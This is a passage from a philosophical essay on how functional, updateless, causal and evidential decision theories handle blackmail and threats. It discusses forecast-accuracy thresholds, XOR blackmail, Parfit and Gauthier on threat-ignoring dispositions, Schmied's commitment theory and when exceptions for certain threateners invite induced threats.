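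A threatener with imperfect forecasts can therefore get an FDT agent to pay by asking for less. Suppose the forecasts in the running example are right 95% of the time. The agent refuses a demand for 10, because it loses 9.5 on average if it pays and 5 if it refuses. If the threatener asks for 5 instead, the agent pays, because paying now loses it only 4.75 on average. The most the threatener can successfully demand is about 5.26. Better forecasts lower this limit, and it reaches zero only when the forecasts are perfect.

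Refusing is easier to justify when the threatener may be bluffing. If the threatener carries out a refused threat only with probability *p*, then *p* × *h* replaces *h* in the condition. If *p* is one half in the running example, an agent that refuses loses 50 on average per threat, and the required accuracy falls from 91% to 83%.

The threatener also wants accurate forecasts, because carrying out a threat costs it *c*. If it thinks a target will pay with probability *r*, it gains from the threat on average only if *r* × *d* exceeds (1 − *r*) × *c*, so *r* must exceed *c*/(*c* + *d*). The mechanical blackmailer has to be 99.9% sure of being paid. In the running example, a threatener that is 75% sure will go ahead.

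Suppose half of all targets would pay. A forecast of payment is then right with probability *q*, so in the running example a threatener profits from acting on its forecasts whenever they are more than 75% accurate. But refusing is the target's better policy only when they are more than 91% accurate. At 80%, a target loses 8 on average if its policy is to pay and 20 if its policy is to refuse, so FDT and UDT agents pay and the threatener profits. The two thresholds differ because the threatener has less to lose than the target. In mechanical blackmail both sides stand to lose $1,000,000, so the thresholds are the same.

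These calculations assume that the threatener keeps acting on its forecasts whatever targets do. If every target of a certain kind refused, and the threatener knew this, it would have no reason to trust a forecast that one of them would pay. It would stop threatening them, *e* would fall to zero, and refusing would be the better policy even if the forecasts were only 80% accurate. But targets can count on this only if they know how the threatener would respond to a change in their policy, and they can't learn that from the formula, which takes *e* and *t* as given.

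### Threats that come anyway

An unresponsive threatener makes the same threats whether or not the target would pay, so *e* = *t*. Refusing is then better only if the harm *h* is less than the payment *d*, in which case nobody would pay anyway. In the running example, an FDT agent that considers refusing still expects to receive the threat, because the threat doesn't depend on its decision procedure. It compares losing 10 with losing 100 and pays. A UDT agent that expects only unresponsive threateners adopts a policy of paying for the same reason. Neither theory needs a special rule for this, since the agent uses the same calculation when it refuses a responsive threatener.

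A threatener who makes forecasts can still be unresponsive, like the one who picks targets by the size of their houses. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that argues for FDT, gives the similar example of a predictor who looks only at people's eye colour. An FDT agent treats her prediction as fixed because it does not depend on how the agent decides.

An unresponsive threatener can still guess right most of the time. Suppose 95% of the shopkeepers in a town would pay for protection, and a gang threatens all of them, guessing that each will pay. The gang is right 95% of the time, which is above the 91% that the running example requires. Yet a shopkeeper who refuses receives just as many threats as one who pays, so he should pay. The threshold for *q* applies only if the forecasts are equally accurate for people who pay and people who refuse, but the gang is right about everyone who pays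 and wrong about everyone who refuses. A target therefore needs to know how many threats it would avoid by refusing, which it can't learn from the threatener's overall accuracy.

Accurate forecasts are not enough either if the threatener ignores them. A spiteful blackmailer might predict her victim's refusal perfectly and start the program anyway. Then *e* and *t* would both be 1, and an FDT agent would pay her if paying still stopped the program.

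In 2026, a participant in an online discussion asked people to stop saying that FDT tells agents never to give in to threats. The participant argued that FDT recommends refusal only against sufficiently good simulators whose behaviour depends on their simulation of the target, and that this condition almost never applies. The first claim is right if "simulator" includes anyone whose forecast depends on how the target decides. An agent that refused every threatener would be following a different rule, closer to the one that the people of dath ilan learn.

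The claim that such threateners almost never exist is harder to assess. Few people could predict a stranger's reply to blackmail with 99.9% accuracy. But if the demand is two thirds of the harm, the required accuracy is only 60%, and people who know each other well can probably predict each other that accurately. It is less clear whether knowing someone's character creates the kind of dependence FDT requires. A blackmailer who avoids a man because he has always been stubborn is responding to something about how he decides, but she is hardly running a copy of his reasoning.

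Another commenter offered Iran as the closest real example of a state that never gives in, and argued that it has done badly as a result. The commenter suggested that each new American administration may persuade itself that Iran will give in, so Iran's past refusals lose some of their deterrent value every four to eight years. If so, *e* is not much lower than *t*, and refusing mostly means suffering the harm. The commenter also pointed out that Iran's adversaries have their own interests in its nuclear programme, so they might do some of the harm even with no hope of changing Iran's behaviour, and that part would not be a threat. The example is weak evidence about FDT, which does not recommend refusing under either condition.

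A target may not know which kind of threatener it faces. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the threatener is unresponsive and a 95% chance that it is a perfect forecaster who threatens only those who will pay. If the target's policy is to pay, either kind will threaten it, and it loses 10. Refusing loses only 5 on average, because then only the unresponsive threatener makes a threat. Refusing is better as long as the chance of an unresponsive threatener is below 10%, so the result depends on the target's initial beliefs. The target would do better still if it could tell the two kinds apart and pay only the unresponsive one, although this would give forecasters a reason to become unresponsive too.

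### XOR blackmail

Writers on FDT often discuss XOR blackmail alongside these cases. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these holds: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. ("XOR" is the logical term for "one or the other but not both".) The letter explains all this. The agent receives it and must decide whether to pay.

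An EDT agent pays. Given that the letter has come, paying would mean that there are no termites, and refusing would mean that there are, so the agent would rather learn that it is losing $1,000 than $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. A CDT agent refuses because the house is already either infested or not, and paying can't change that. An FDT agent refuses because its decision affects whether the letter comes, but not whether there are termites.

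*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives an FDT agent's expected loss as $1,000,000 × *P* if it refuses, where *P* is the probability of termites, and $1,000 more if it pays. This slightly overstates the cost of paying, which adds only $1,000 × (1 − *P*), because an agent that would pay receives the letter only when there are no termites. Refusing is still better unless termites are certain, in which case an agent that would pay never gets the letter and the two policies cost the same.

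Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, which they call evidential blackmail, shows how much an EDT agent can lose in this way. The bad news there is a company scandal, which has a probability of 0.4% and would cost the agent $150 million. The researcher asks for $100 million. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average. An agent that pays loses the same amount to the scandal and also hands over $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, for an average loss of $100.2 million.

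XOR blackmail is not a threat as defined here, because the letter-writer harms nobody, even if the agent refuses. The accuracy threshold does not apply to it either. CDT and FDT agents refuse however accurate the predictions are, because paying never averts any harm. But EDT agents are vulnerable even to poor predictors. If the rumour of termites has an even chance of being true, an EDT agent pays any letter-writer whose predictions are right more than 50.05% of the time.

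The difference matters when people cite XOR blackmail as evidence that FDT agents resist extortion. A CDT agent also refuses the termite letter, but it pays the mechanical blackmailer. Refusing the mechanical blackmailer makes sense only because it prevents her from sending the letter. To refuse her, an agent therefore needs a theory that treats the letter as depending on its answer, and CDT doesn't do so once the letter has arrived.

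### What the theories do with the letter

Yudkowsky and Soares are not entirely clear about how an FDT agent should treat a letter it has received. Their general FDT formula does not condition on what the agent has observed. But when they work through the puzzle they consider equivalent to the hitchhiker's, they write the observation into the formula, yet their calculations still include cases where the agent observes something else.

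The agent's answer to blackmail depends on whether it conditions on having received the letter. If it did, refusing a blackmailer with an error rate of 0.0009 would mean losing $1,000,000 for certain, so the agent would pay. With a perfect blackmailer, the expected loss from refusing would be undefined, because an agent that refuses has no chance of receiving the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly intend the agent to refuse, so it must not condition on the letter. MacDermott and colleagues define their FDT agent as maximising E[U | do(decision rule)], which leaves out the observation.

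That definition settles the matter for a model in which the possible observations are already listed. But a real agent must learn from most of what it sees, including the evidence that a blackmailer can predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an agent's model of the world might be a set of beliefs it has updated on its observations, but they don't say which observations should update the model and which should only be inputs to the decision procedure. A letter could plausibly both update the model and be an input, since it is evidence about who sent it and calls for a response.

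The target in the earlier example gives a 5% chance to an unresponsive threatener and a 95% chance to a perfect forecaster. Suppose it uses the threat to update its beliefs about the threatener, but still treats a forecaster's threat as depending on its answer. If it expects to refuse, it infers that only the unresponsive threatener could have threatened it, so it should pay. If it expects to pay, it learns nothing from the threat, because both threateners would have made it. The chance that the threatener is unresponsive stays at 5%, so the target should refuse. Whichever answer it expects to give, the other one looks better. An updateless agent avoids this by choosing its policy before it takes the threat into account.

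Imperfect forecasts make it even harder to tell what depends on the agent's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that an agent's outputs should still vary with those of a decent but imperfect model of it, but also that there is no full theory of when two procedures are similar enough. Without such a theory, an agent can't calculate *e* for a threatener who understands it only roughly, as most actual threateners do.

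*On Functional Decision Theory* raises a more basic difficulty. If a procedure outputs "refuse", that is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, including both that the letter would come and that it would not. The author wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that pays, which is not a mathematical falsehood. In mechanical blackmail this seems to give the same answer, since the blackmailer would have predicted either kind of agent correctly.

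The same author asks whether supposing a different output for one problem leaves the outputs for other problems unchanged. An agent might receive two letters that differ only in the blackmailer's name. If its answers must change together, it can't consider paying one blackmailer without counting the cost of paying the other. If they can change separately, it can weigh each letter on its own and perhaps pay one of them. The version of FDT that chooses a whole policy would at least let the agent compare every combination of answers. In mechanical blackmail, both versions give the same verdict even though the case has two agents, because the blackmailer follows a fixed rule and there is only one kind of letter.

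Leaving the letter out of the calculation can make the target lose more once a threat arrives. The target with the 5% chance of meeting an unresponsive threatener adopts a policy of refusing, because refusing loses 5 on average and paying loses 10. If a threat arrives, the target can be certain that it comes from the unresponsive threatener, since a perfect forecaster would not have threatened a target that refuses. Paying would now save the target 90, but a UDT agent still refuses and loses 100.

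## Whether refusing is rational once the threat has been made

A target that refuses and loses 100 may have had the better policy, but it doesn't follow that refusing was rational once the threat had been made. Arguments about FDT often conflate three claims: that being disposed to refuse is beneficial, that acquiring this disposition is rational, and that refusing is rational even after the threat has been made.

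The target that sees a 5% chance of an unresponsive threatener and a 95% chance of a perfect forecaster saves 5 on average by being a refuser. If it could become one only through training that costs 6, the training would be irrational, even though the target would be better off as a refuser. Now suppose it got the disposition for free, and a threat arrives. Paying would now save it 90. Someone who approved of everything the target had done so far could still think it should pay.

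Almost everyone in this debate agrees that being known to refuse threats can be an advantage, but they disagree about whether that advantage makes the act of refusing rational.

### Parfit's island

Parfit's best-known example appears in *Reasons and Persons*, under the headings "My Slavery" and "How I End My Slavery", and again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his character from the other. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller and makes the other his slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The slave can free himself only by becoming a threat-ignorer. Once he does, the bomber can see the change and has no further use for threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both to pieces unless he gets a coconut. If the former slave ignores this threat, as he is now disposed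 to do, they both die.

Parfit thinks the slave was rational to become a threat-ignorer but would be irrational to ignore this threat. He adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, to meet the objection that death is hardly worse than going back to slavery. The former slave now has only to hand over the coconut, and he will soon be free. Like the mechanical blackmailer's rare mistake, the lapse leads to a threat against someone the threatener would normally have left alone.

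In another case, which Parfit names after Schelling, a robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now pointless, and prepares to leave. Meanwhile the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but the beating and burning achieve nothing, because the robber already knows what the drug does. If an act were rational whenever it came from a disposition worth having, these acts would be rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

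He makes a similar point about beliefs. Perhaps people find it easier to become threat-ignorers if they believe that ignoring threats is rational. That would give them a reason to want the belief, but not evidence that it is true. A demon might reward everyone who believed that a rational agent must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, but the belief would still be false.

### Gauthier's changes of mind

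Parfit's opponent in this argument was David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As MacIntosh summarises the book in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because this brings the highest utility a person can in practice attain. Once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier's term for someone who chooses dispositions to maximise his utility, and then does what they require even when another act would get him more, was "constrained maximiser".

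Gauthier defended nuclear deterrence in the same way. A country may be right to form the intention to retaliate, since forming it may prevent an attack. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating would only do further useless harm. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, describes the paradox that it may be right to form the intention and wrong to fulfil it. Anthony Kenny tried to resolve it by arguing that forming the intention is wrong, and Gauthier by arguing that fulfilling it is right. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agrees with Gauthier, arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Lewis thought that whether it is right to form the intention and whether it is right to fulfil it were independent questions.

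A target that refuses threats is in much the same position as the country. It relies on its known refusal to keep threats away, and when one comes anyway, it has to decide whether to suffer for a deterrent that has just failed. Gauthier's reason for carrying out the failed policy was that its expected value to the agent had "depended on her willingness to stick to her guns". Parfit replies, "So what?" The agent's expectations may have depended on that willingness, but this doesn't explain why she should remain faithful to the policy now.

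Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replied that the policy requires only the intention or disposition to act, and that the actions themselves are unwelcome side effects.

Gauthier changed his test for when it is rational to act on a disposition in response to cases like the coconut. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the test, which give different answers in the running example. Suppose a known refuser receives a threat by mistake. In the middle column of the table, the refuser's reputation has not yet prevented any demands, while in the right-hand column it has already prevented twelve demands for 10.

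| It is rational to act on a disposition if… | Nothing saved so far | Twelve demands avoided |
|---|---|---|
| acquiring it reasonably seemed beneficial at the time | Refuse | Refuse |
| acquiring it still seems beneficial, counting past and future | Pay | Refuse |
| having it is beneficial now | Pay | Pay |

Gauthier began with the test in the top row and later moved to the one below it. The later test gives the answer "refuse" because it compares whole histories. Without the disposition, the target would have paid thirteen times and lost 130, whereas with it the target loses only 100, even if it refuses now. But if the target had avoided eight demands instead of twelve, it would have lost only 90 without the disposition, and the answer would change to "pay". This is odd, because the target keeps its past savings whatever it does, and its present choice is the same in both cases. The test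 in the bottom row avoids this problem, but as Parfit points out, it also permits people to break a promise whenever they can do so secretly and to their own advantage, and Gauthier's project was to show that they shouldn't.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier takes back his defence of deterrence but still holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it recommends. He applies this to a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's. A donor who is a shrewd judge of intentions will give you a million dollars if he believes at midnight that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and whether you actually drink it doesn't affect the money. Gauthier says you should drink it, because you couldn't sincerely intend to if you thought it would be irrational when the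 time came, and you end up better off with the million and a day's illness than with neither.

He came to think that threats differ from assurances. Someone who has to honour an assurance has normally already got what she wanted from giving it, whereas someone who has to carry out a threat has just learned that it didn't work and would have been better off never making it. Carrying out a threat is therefore normally irrational.

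This distinction matters for FDT because it separates two cases that the theory treats alike. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is alive because the driver believed he would pay, whereas a target that is threatened despite being disposed to refuse has not benefited from that disposition on this occasion. On Gauthier's later view, a person can consistently pay both the driver and the blackmailer, even though the better policy is to pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer.

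The later view can leave an agent worse off, as Gauthier shows with an example. A farmer wants a neighbour's help with the harvest and would have to help in return. If they help each other, the farmer has an 80% chance of being lucky and getting 8, and otherwise gets 0. Making the deal and keeping it therefore gives him 6.4 on average, compared with 5 if neither helps. But if he keeps only those promises that turn out to have benefited him, he will break this one when he is unlucky. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 without a deal. Since the farmer would return the help only 80% of the time, the deal would give the neighbour 8 on average, so the neighbour turns it down and the farmer is left with 5. A farmer who followed the policy that looked best beforehand, as a UDT agent does, would get 6.4 on average.

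Gauthier partly repairs this by letting agents adopt general policies. A firm with a policy of retaliating against price cuts can rationally retaliate at a loss if having the policy still leaves it better off than having none. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, whose failure would do more harm than the policy could ever make up for. He mentions in passing that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to a would-be threatener, but doesn't develop the idea. If the same test applied to targets, a target whose policy of refusing had saved it enough, or was expected to, could rationally refuse a demand for 10, but the former slave should hand over the coconut.

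He concedes at the end that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who follows it will do best as judged from every point in time. This limit also applies to FDT and UDT. An agent following either theory judges refusal from the point of view before the threat, while critics of the theories judge it from the point of view after.

### Blackmailers who almost never make mistakes

Wolfgang Schwarz, who notes that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's proposal, objects to it on similar grounds in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If she blackmails him and he exposes her, both suffer, because his secret and her blackmail become public. Paying hush money is better for him, and she knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. She would leave him alone if she knew he was irrational enough to expose her. Decision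 theorists have traditionally concluded that Donald would be better off irrational, but according to FDT, exposing her is the rational choice.

Schwarz thinks it is insane to refuse when a single payment of $1 would avoid ruin. In his example, the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't earn a useful reputation. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

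Defenders of FDT usually answer that FDT agents do better. But among people who have received the demand, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything. Refusers do better only if we also count those whom the blackmailer never approached. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count them. Even then, the result depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish FDT agents. He thinks a better test of a theory of rational choice is how it performs across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent got into them.

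He also thinks an engineer could get much the same protection by changing what the agent cares about. If Donald is proud and would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than submit, CDT tells him to expose her. In the running example, a CDT target refuses if it values defiance at more than 90. If it values defiance at 95, refusing is worth −5 to it and paying is worth −10. A threatener who knows this stays away, so the target is protected without any change to decision theory. But a target with this kind of pride also defies unresponsive threateners, taking 100 in harm each time to save 10. An FDT agent that recognised such a threatener would pay.

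The blogger omnizoid imagines a blackmailer who makes such errors far more rarely. He picks one victim a year, and the chance that the victim is someone who wouldn't give in is one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). You are this year's victim, and unless you hand over a dollar, he will tell the world your most embarrassing secrets. omnizoid thinks it would be "totally crazy" to refuse.

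In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn replies that FDT is right to refuse if the odds describe how accurately the blackmailer predicts each person's answer. If exposure is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a person who would pay will almost certainly lose $1, while a person who would refuse has one chance in a googol of losing the million. But Heighn notes that the odds could instead mean that the blackmailer threatens everybody and only one person in a googol refuses. FDT then recommends paying, because refusing would not prevent the threat.

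The verdict also depends on the agent having almost no doubt about the story. If the agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that this blackmailer threatens people regardless, a policy of refusing costs $1 on average, the same as a policy of paying. With any greater doubt, an FDT agent pays. Nobody could reasonably be that certain about a stranger's methods, so a real FDT agent would hand over the dollar. This makes the example less of a problem for FDT in practice, but it doesn't answer Schwarz. He could reduce the harm or raise the demand until refusing was the better policy again, and then ask whether it is rational for someone who has already received the letter to refuse.

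Schwarz gives one more case, which involves no threat. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent would. Heighn objects that the comparison is unfair because the father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows. If each son had a father who shared his theory, the CDT sons would never have been born. That objection to the comparison seems reasonable, but it is still odd that the man makes himself miserable for the sake of a birth that has already happened.

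### Knowing that this is the losing case

The best defence of refusing is that we should judge an act as the output of a policy and accept the rare losses the policy brings. If 50 of a thousand targets will meet an unresponsive threatener and the other 950 a perfect forecaster, a policy of refusing halves their total losses, although the 50 bear all the remaining losses. Before anyone knows who will meet whom, each target should prefer that they all refuse.

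But once the threats have gone out, each of the 50 knows that it is one of the 50. The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case that illustrates this problem. You must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that would burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left only because she predicted that you would take Right, and her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. You can see the bomb, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did. FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent that is certain what each option would bring about should choose the one with the better result.

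Heighn answers that the agent decides twice, first in the predictor's model and then in the agent's own head, and that the principle should apply to the first decision. When that decision is made, choosing Left almost guarantees that the agent lives and keeps the $100. This explains why choosing Left is a good policy, which MacAskill could accept, but it gives no reason to choose Left to a person who is looking at the bomb and already knows what was predicted.

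A defender of FDT could deny that the agent knows this. In the comments on Schwarz's essay, a reader quotes the LessWrong user dxu, who suggests, much as Soares and Fallenstein do, that the "you" in the story might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and very probably does if you would refuse. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

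Even an agent that doubts whether it is the real target might pay. Suppose a CDT target in the running example thinks it may be only the threatener's model, and expects the real target to pay. Refusing saves the real target 10 if the agent is the model, but costs an extra 90 if the agent is the real target. It should therefore refuse only if it is more than 90% confident that it is the model. Many forecasters also don't run a model capable of such doubts. A blackmailer who relies on her victim's reputation for stubbornness, for example, gives him no reason to doubt that he is real.

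The other option is to grant that the agent knows it is in the losing case and deny that this matters, as UDT openly does. But it is hard to explain why the target should still care how its policy looked before the threat. If the thousand targets are separate people, those who escaped are strangers, and a selfish target has no reason to suffer for them. If there is only one target, it had a 95% chance of meeting a forecaster, but it now knows that this did not happen. Refusing would serve its goals if it cared about how things go across all the possibilities it once took seriously, but maximising expected utility does not require it to care about that.

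Parfit's remark about side effects fits the drug well, because the robber responds to the drug and not to the burning manuscripts. It fits blackmail less well, because the mechanical blackmailer responds to a forecast of the target's answer. Being disposed to refuse means, at least in part, that one would refuse when the letter came. An agent that plans to reconsider if a threat gets through doesn't have that disposition, and a good forecaster will notice. So anyone who says both that the target should be a refuser and that it should pay now is recommending a combination that no transparent target can have. Parfit accepts this. He thinks that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, and that this is no objection to a theory of rationality.

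His position is consistent and seems right about what is best for the target once the threat has arrived, while FDT and UDT seem right about which agent one would want to be beforehand. The coconut case doesn't show which of these "rational" should mean.

### Commitment instead of rational choice

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes to stop arguing about the word "rational". He suggests that the people who developed FDT and UDT, many of them on the forum LessWrong, were never really offering a theory of rational choice. He starts from the agreed point that you should commit yourself to refusing a predictor's blackmail if you can do so before the threat. He then proposes covering all such cases at once with a "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

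A person who has made the commitment behaves, for practical purposes, like an FDT agent, but she needn't believe that her choice affects a past prediction or that refusing is rational. She can use decision theory to work out which choices are rational, and commitment theory to force her future self to be irrational. Schmied compares the commitment to telling yourself to get up early and then getting up even though you don't feel like it. In his version of the bomb case, the agent weeps, reaches for the safe box, finds that he can't take it, and burns to death out of loyalty to his past self.

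A commenter on the essay, apparently the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, makes a similar distinction. He argues that CDT is right about which act is rational, that FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational, and that we wrongly assume the rational algorithm must output the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between act utilitarianism, which judges single acts by their consequences, and rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules by theirs.

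This settles much of the disagreement between Schwarz and Heighn. Schwarz can still call it insane to refuse the $1 demand while agreeing that people should become refusers if they can. Heighn can have people refuse even if refusing isn't called rational. CDT's defenders could make a related argument from what Meacham discusses as the Binding Principle, which says that a theory's bad results don't count against it if they occur only for agents that cannot bind themselves. If a CDT target paid a blackmailer, the principle would blame the target's inability to commit rather than CDT. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. Schmied's proposal doesn't depend on it, since the proposal is a guide to how people should act and leaves open whether CDT is at fault.

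Schmied's argument leaves open whether people can keep the great commitment. Someone who commits to getting up early loses an hour's sleep, but someone who commits to refusing threats could lose their life. A threatener who suspects that the target will give in when facing death has reason to go ahead, so the commitment deters him only as far as he believes the target will keep it. Schmied accepts that how far anyone could do so is an empirical question.

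Another commenter points out that the commitment would also make people updateless only about things they learn after making it. Someone who first hears of the idea after receiving a blackmail letter would lose by applying the commitment to that letter, so by his own standards he shouldn't. A fully updateless agent would refuse that blackmailer too, if refusing had been the better policy. Forecasts made before the commitment raise the same problem. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting our earlier selves in enough detail. The researcher in retro blackmail is an exception, because he has the agent's original source code.

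The new name also doesn't help anyone work out which commitments would have been good. That still requires knowing how a threatener's behaviour depends on the target's, and Schmied says that commitment theory needs an account of this from elsewhere. He doesn't prefer the framing himself and thinks the LessWrong view is closer to the truth. He expects any attempt to justify taking the box with the bomb to run into metaphysical questions about other possible worlds.

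Parfit's question also arises once the committed person finds that she could break her commitment. If she asks whether she should, "I committed myself" is Gauthier's old answer, and Parfit can again reply "So what?" If she finds that she can't break it, she has nothing left to decide, but Parfit would say that this doesn't make her act rational either. The former slave who cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut may deserve sympathy, but his refusal still gets him killed while the rescue party is on the beach.

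## Exceptions for particular kinds of threatener

A target that refuses every threat loses 100 each time it meets an unresponsive threatener, one that a refusal can't deter. If the target makes an exception and concedes to these threateners, it saves 90 each time. But other threateners, who would otherwise have made no threat, can then collect 10 by becoming unresponsive or pretending to be.

### How an exception brings threats back

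The argument against exceptions has four premises:

1. Threateners can find out about the exception or predict it.
2. A threatener can join the excepted kind, imitate it or hire one of its members at a cost *k* that is lower than the demand *d*.
3. Some threateners respond to incentives, so they will spend *k* to collect *d*.
4. The target can't tell those who joined on purpose from those who belonged to the kind anyway.

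If all four hold, threateners use the excepted form to make threats that nobody would otherwise have made, and the target concedes to them. Suppose a target refuses everyone except threateners who have lost the ability to back down. A threatener who can give up that ability at a loss of 4 now comes out 6 ahead. Without the exception, he would have lost the 4 and another 30 by carrying out the threat, so he would have left the target alone.

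The argument fails if any of its premises is false, so making one of them false might make an exception safe. One way is to keep the exception secret. A company might announce that it never pays ransoms but keep a sealed instruction to pay if lives are at stake. This works only if the first payment doesn't reveal the exception, and it doesn't protect the company against a forecaster who can model how it decides.

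Keeping the exception partly secret still helps deter threats. Suppose a threatener thinks that the exception exists with probability *r*, and that binding himself would reduce his payoff by 4. On average he gains 10*r* − 30(1 − *r*) − 4, so he binds himself and makes the threat only if *r* is above 85%. If he can merely appear bound for the same reduction of 4, he can back down after a refusal without further loss, so he makes the threat whenever *r* is above 40%. An exception for something that threateners can fake therefore needs much better secrecy than an exception for something they must actually do.

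Another way is to make an exception only for a kind of threatener that is expensive to become. If becoming one costs 15, nobody does it to collect 10. But the target must also limit what it will pay, because a threatener who has spent 15 can demand 20, and a target that only compares the demand with the threatened harm will pay if the harm is greater than 20. The cost per threat also matters. A reputation for madness might cost 60 to build, but a threatener who uses it on twenty targets has spent only 3 on each. Such a reputation has other drawbacks, since people usually walk away from someone they think is irrational if they can, and two people who both have this reputation are likely to hurt each other.

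An exception is also safe if nobody who could use it responds to incentives. Suppose a delirious patient threatens to tear out his drip unless the nurse brings him a second pudding. She can give in without worrying that healthy people will feign delirium to get pudding. An exception is also safe if the target can tell who joined the excepted kind deliberately, because it can then give in only to the others, and nobody gains by joining deliberately. This last approach is the most attractive because it works even against clever and well-informed threateners, but it requires the target to know a great deal.

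### Natural and induced threats

Even if all the premises hold, the exception may still be worth having, depending on how many threats it brings. A threat is natural if the threatener would make it whatever the target's policy was, and induced if the threatener makes it only because the target's policy would reward it. The literature doesn't seem to contain a count of the two kinds, but one is easy to make.

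Suppose that, over some period, *n* natural threats of the excepted kind would arrive, and that the exception would add *m* induced ones. Suppose also that the threateners carry out any threat that the target refuses. A target without the exception loses *n* × *h*, because only the natural threats come. A target with the exception pays *d* to everybody and loses (*n* + *m*) × *d*. The exception pays only if

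*n*(*h* − *d*) > *m* × *d*

In the running example, this means 90*n* must be greater than 10*m*. With one natural threat, the exception is justified if there are fewer than nine induced threats. At nine, both policies lose 100, and above nine, refusing everybody loses less.

In mechanical blackmail, the demand is a thousandth of the harm, so a single natural threat would justify the exception until the exception induced 999 more threats. In the computer virus case, the demand is two thirds of the harm, and one induced threat for every two natural ones is too many. Exceptions are easiest to defend when the demand is small relative to the harm. Threateners who understood this could preserve an exception by demanding less, although each would prefer that the others lowered their demands instead.

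A target can also lose from an exception for years while believing that the exception helps. Suppose it receives one natural threat and 19 induced ones, and pays 10 each time, for a total of 200. Each time it faced a loss of 100, so it calculates that it has saved 1,800. If it had refused every threat, it would have received only the natural one and lost 100. The target can't discover this by studying the threats it receives, because a good imitation of a natural threat looks like a real one. It would have to compare its losses with those of similar targets that are known never to pay.

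Usually the target has to guess *n* and *m* before it has any such evidence. The essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes the general dilemma. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information, such as what kind of threatener it faces, can respond better in some situations, but others may exploit that dependence. In the discussion below the essay, its author argues that any rule for when to allow this must depend on the agent's beliefs, so updateless agents with different priors will decide differently. Two UDT agents could therefore make different exceptions without either making a mistake in reasoning.

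Yudkowsky objects in the same discussion that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning something unless somebody is willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing. That seems right. A target can safely learn that a threatener has bound himself, as long as its policy isn't to give in to threateners who do this.

### Threats that have already arrived

An exception for threats that have already been made covers every threat, because the target responds only after a threat is made. This is the most tempting exception because the target can accept that refusing was a good policy and still reason that refusing can no longer prevent this threat. A threatener qualifies just by making a threat, so *k* is zero, and a target with this exception gives in to every threat, though it may still believe that it refuses them.

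One critic of FDT insisted that a blackmailed agent has to take the letter as given. A reader replied that if an agent accepts this reasoning, others can work out which facts about its own conduct it will treat as settled, and then arrange those facts to suit themselves. In an older discussion of who benefits from committing first, a participant remarked that an early commitment works only because the person who learns of it finds it rational to make an exception in that one case.

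In a more careful version of the exception, a target known to refuse may reason that any threat it still receives probably came from someone it can't deter. The target with a 5% chance of meeting an unresponsive threatener and a 95% chance of meeting a perfect forecaster could even be certain that the threatener was unresponsive. The target therefore seems able to tell natural threats from induced ones, which should make the exception safe.

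But the evidence is good only as long as the target doesn't act on it. If the target's policy is to pay whoever gets through, the forecaster predicts this and gets through as well. Then 95 of every hundred threats are induced, or 19 for each natural one, which is about twice the highest ratio at which the exception is still worthwhile.

A fixed cutoff date works better. The target could pay blackmailers whose letters were already in the post when it adopted its policy and refuse all later ones. No later threatener can qualify, so this exception induces no threats unless the earlier senders foresaw it. The target must then keep that date fixed, because if it moves the date to cover one awkward letter, the next blackmailer has reason to expect it to do so again.

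### Threateners too irrational or too simple to predict anyone

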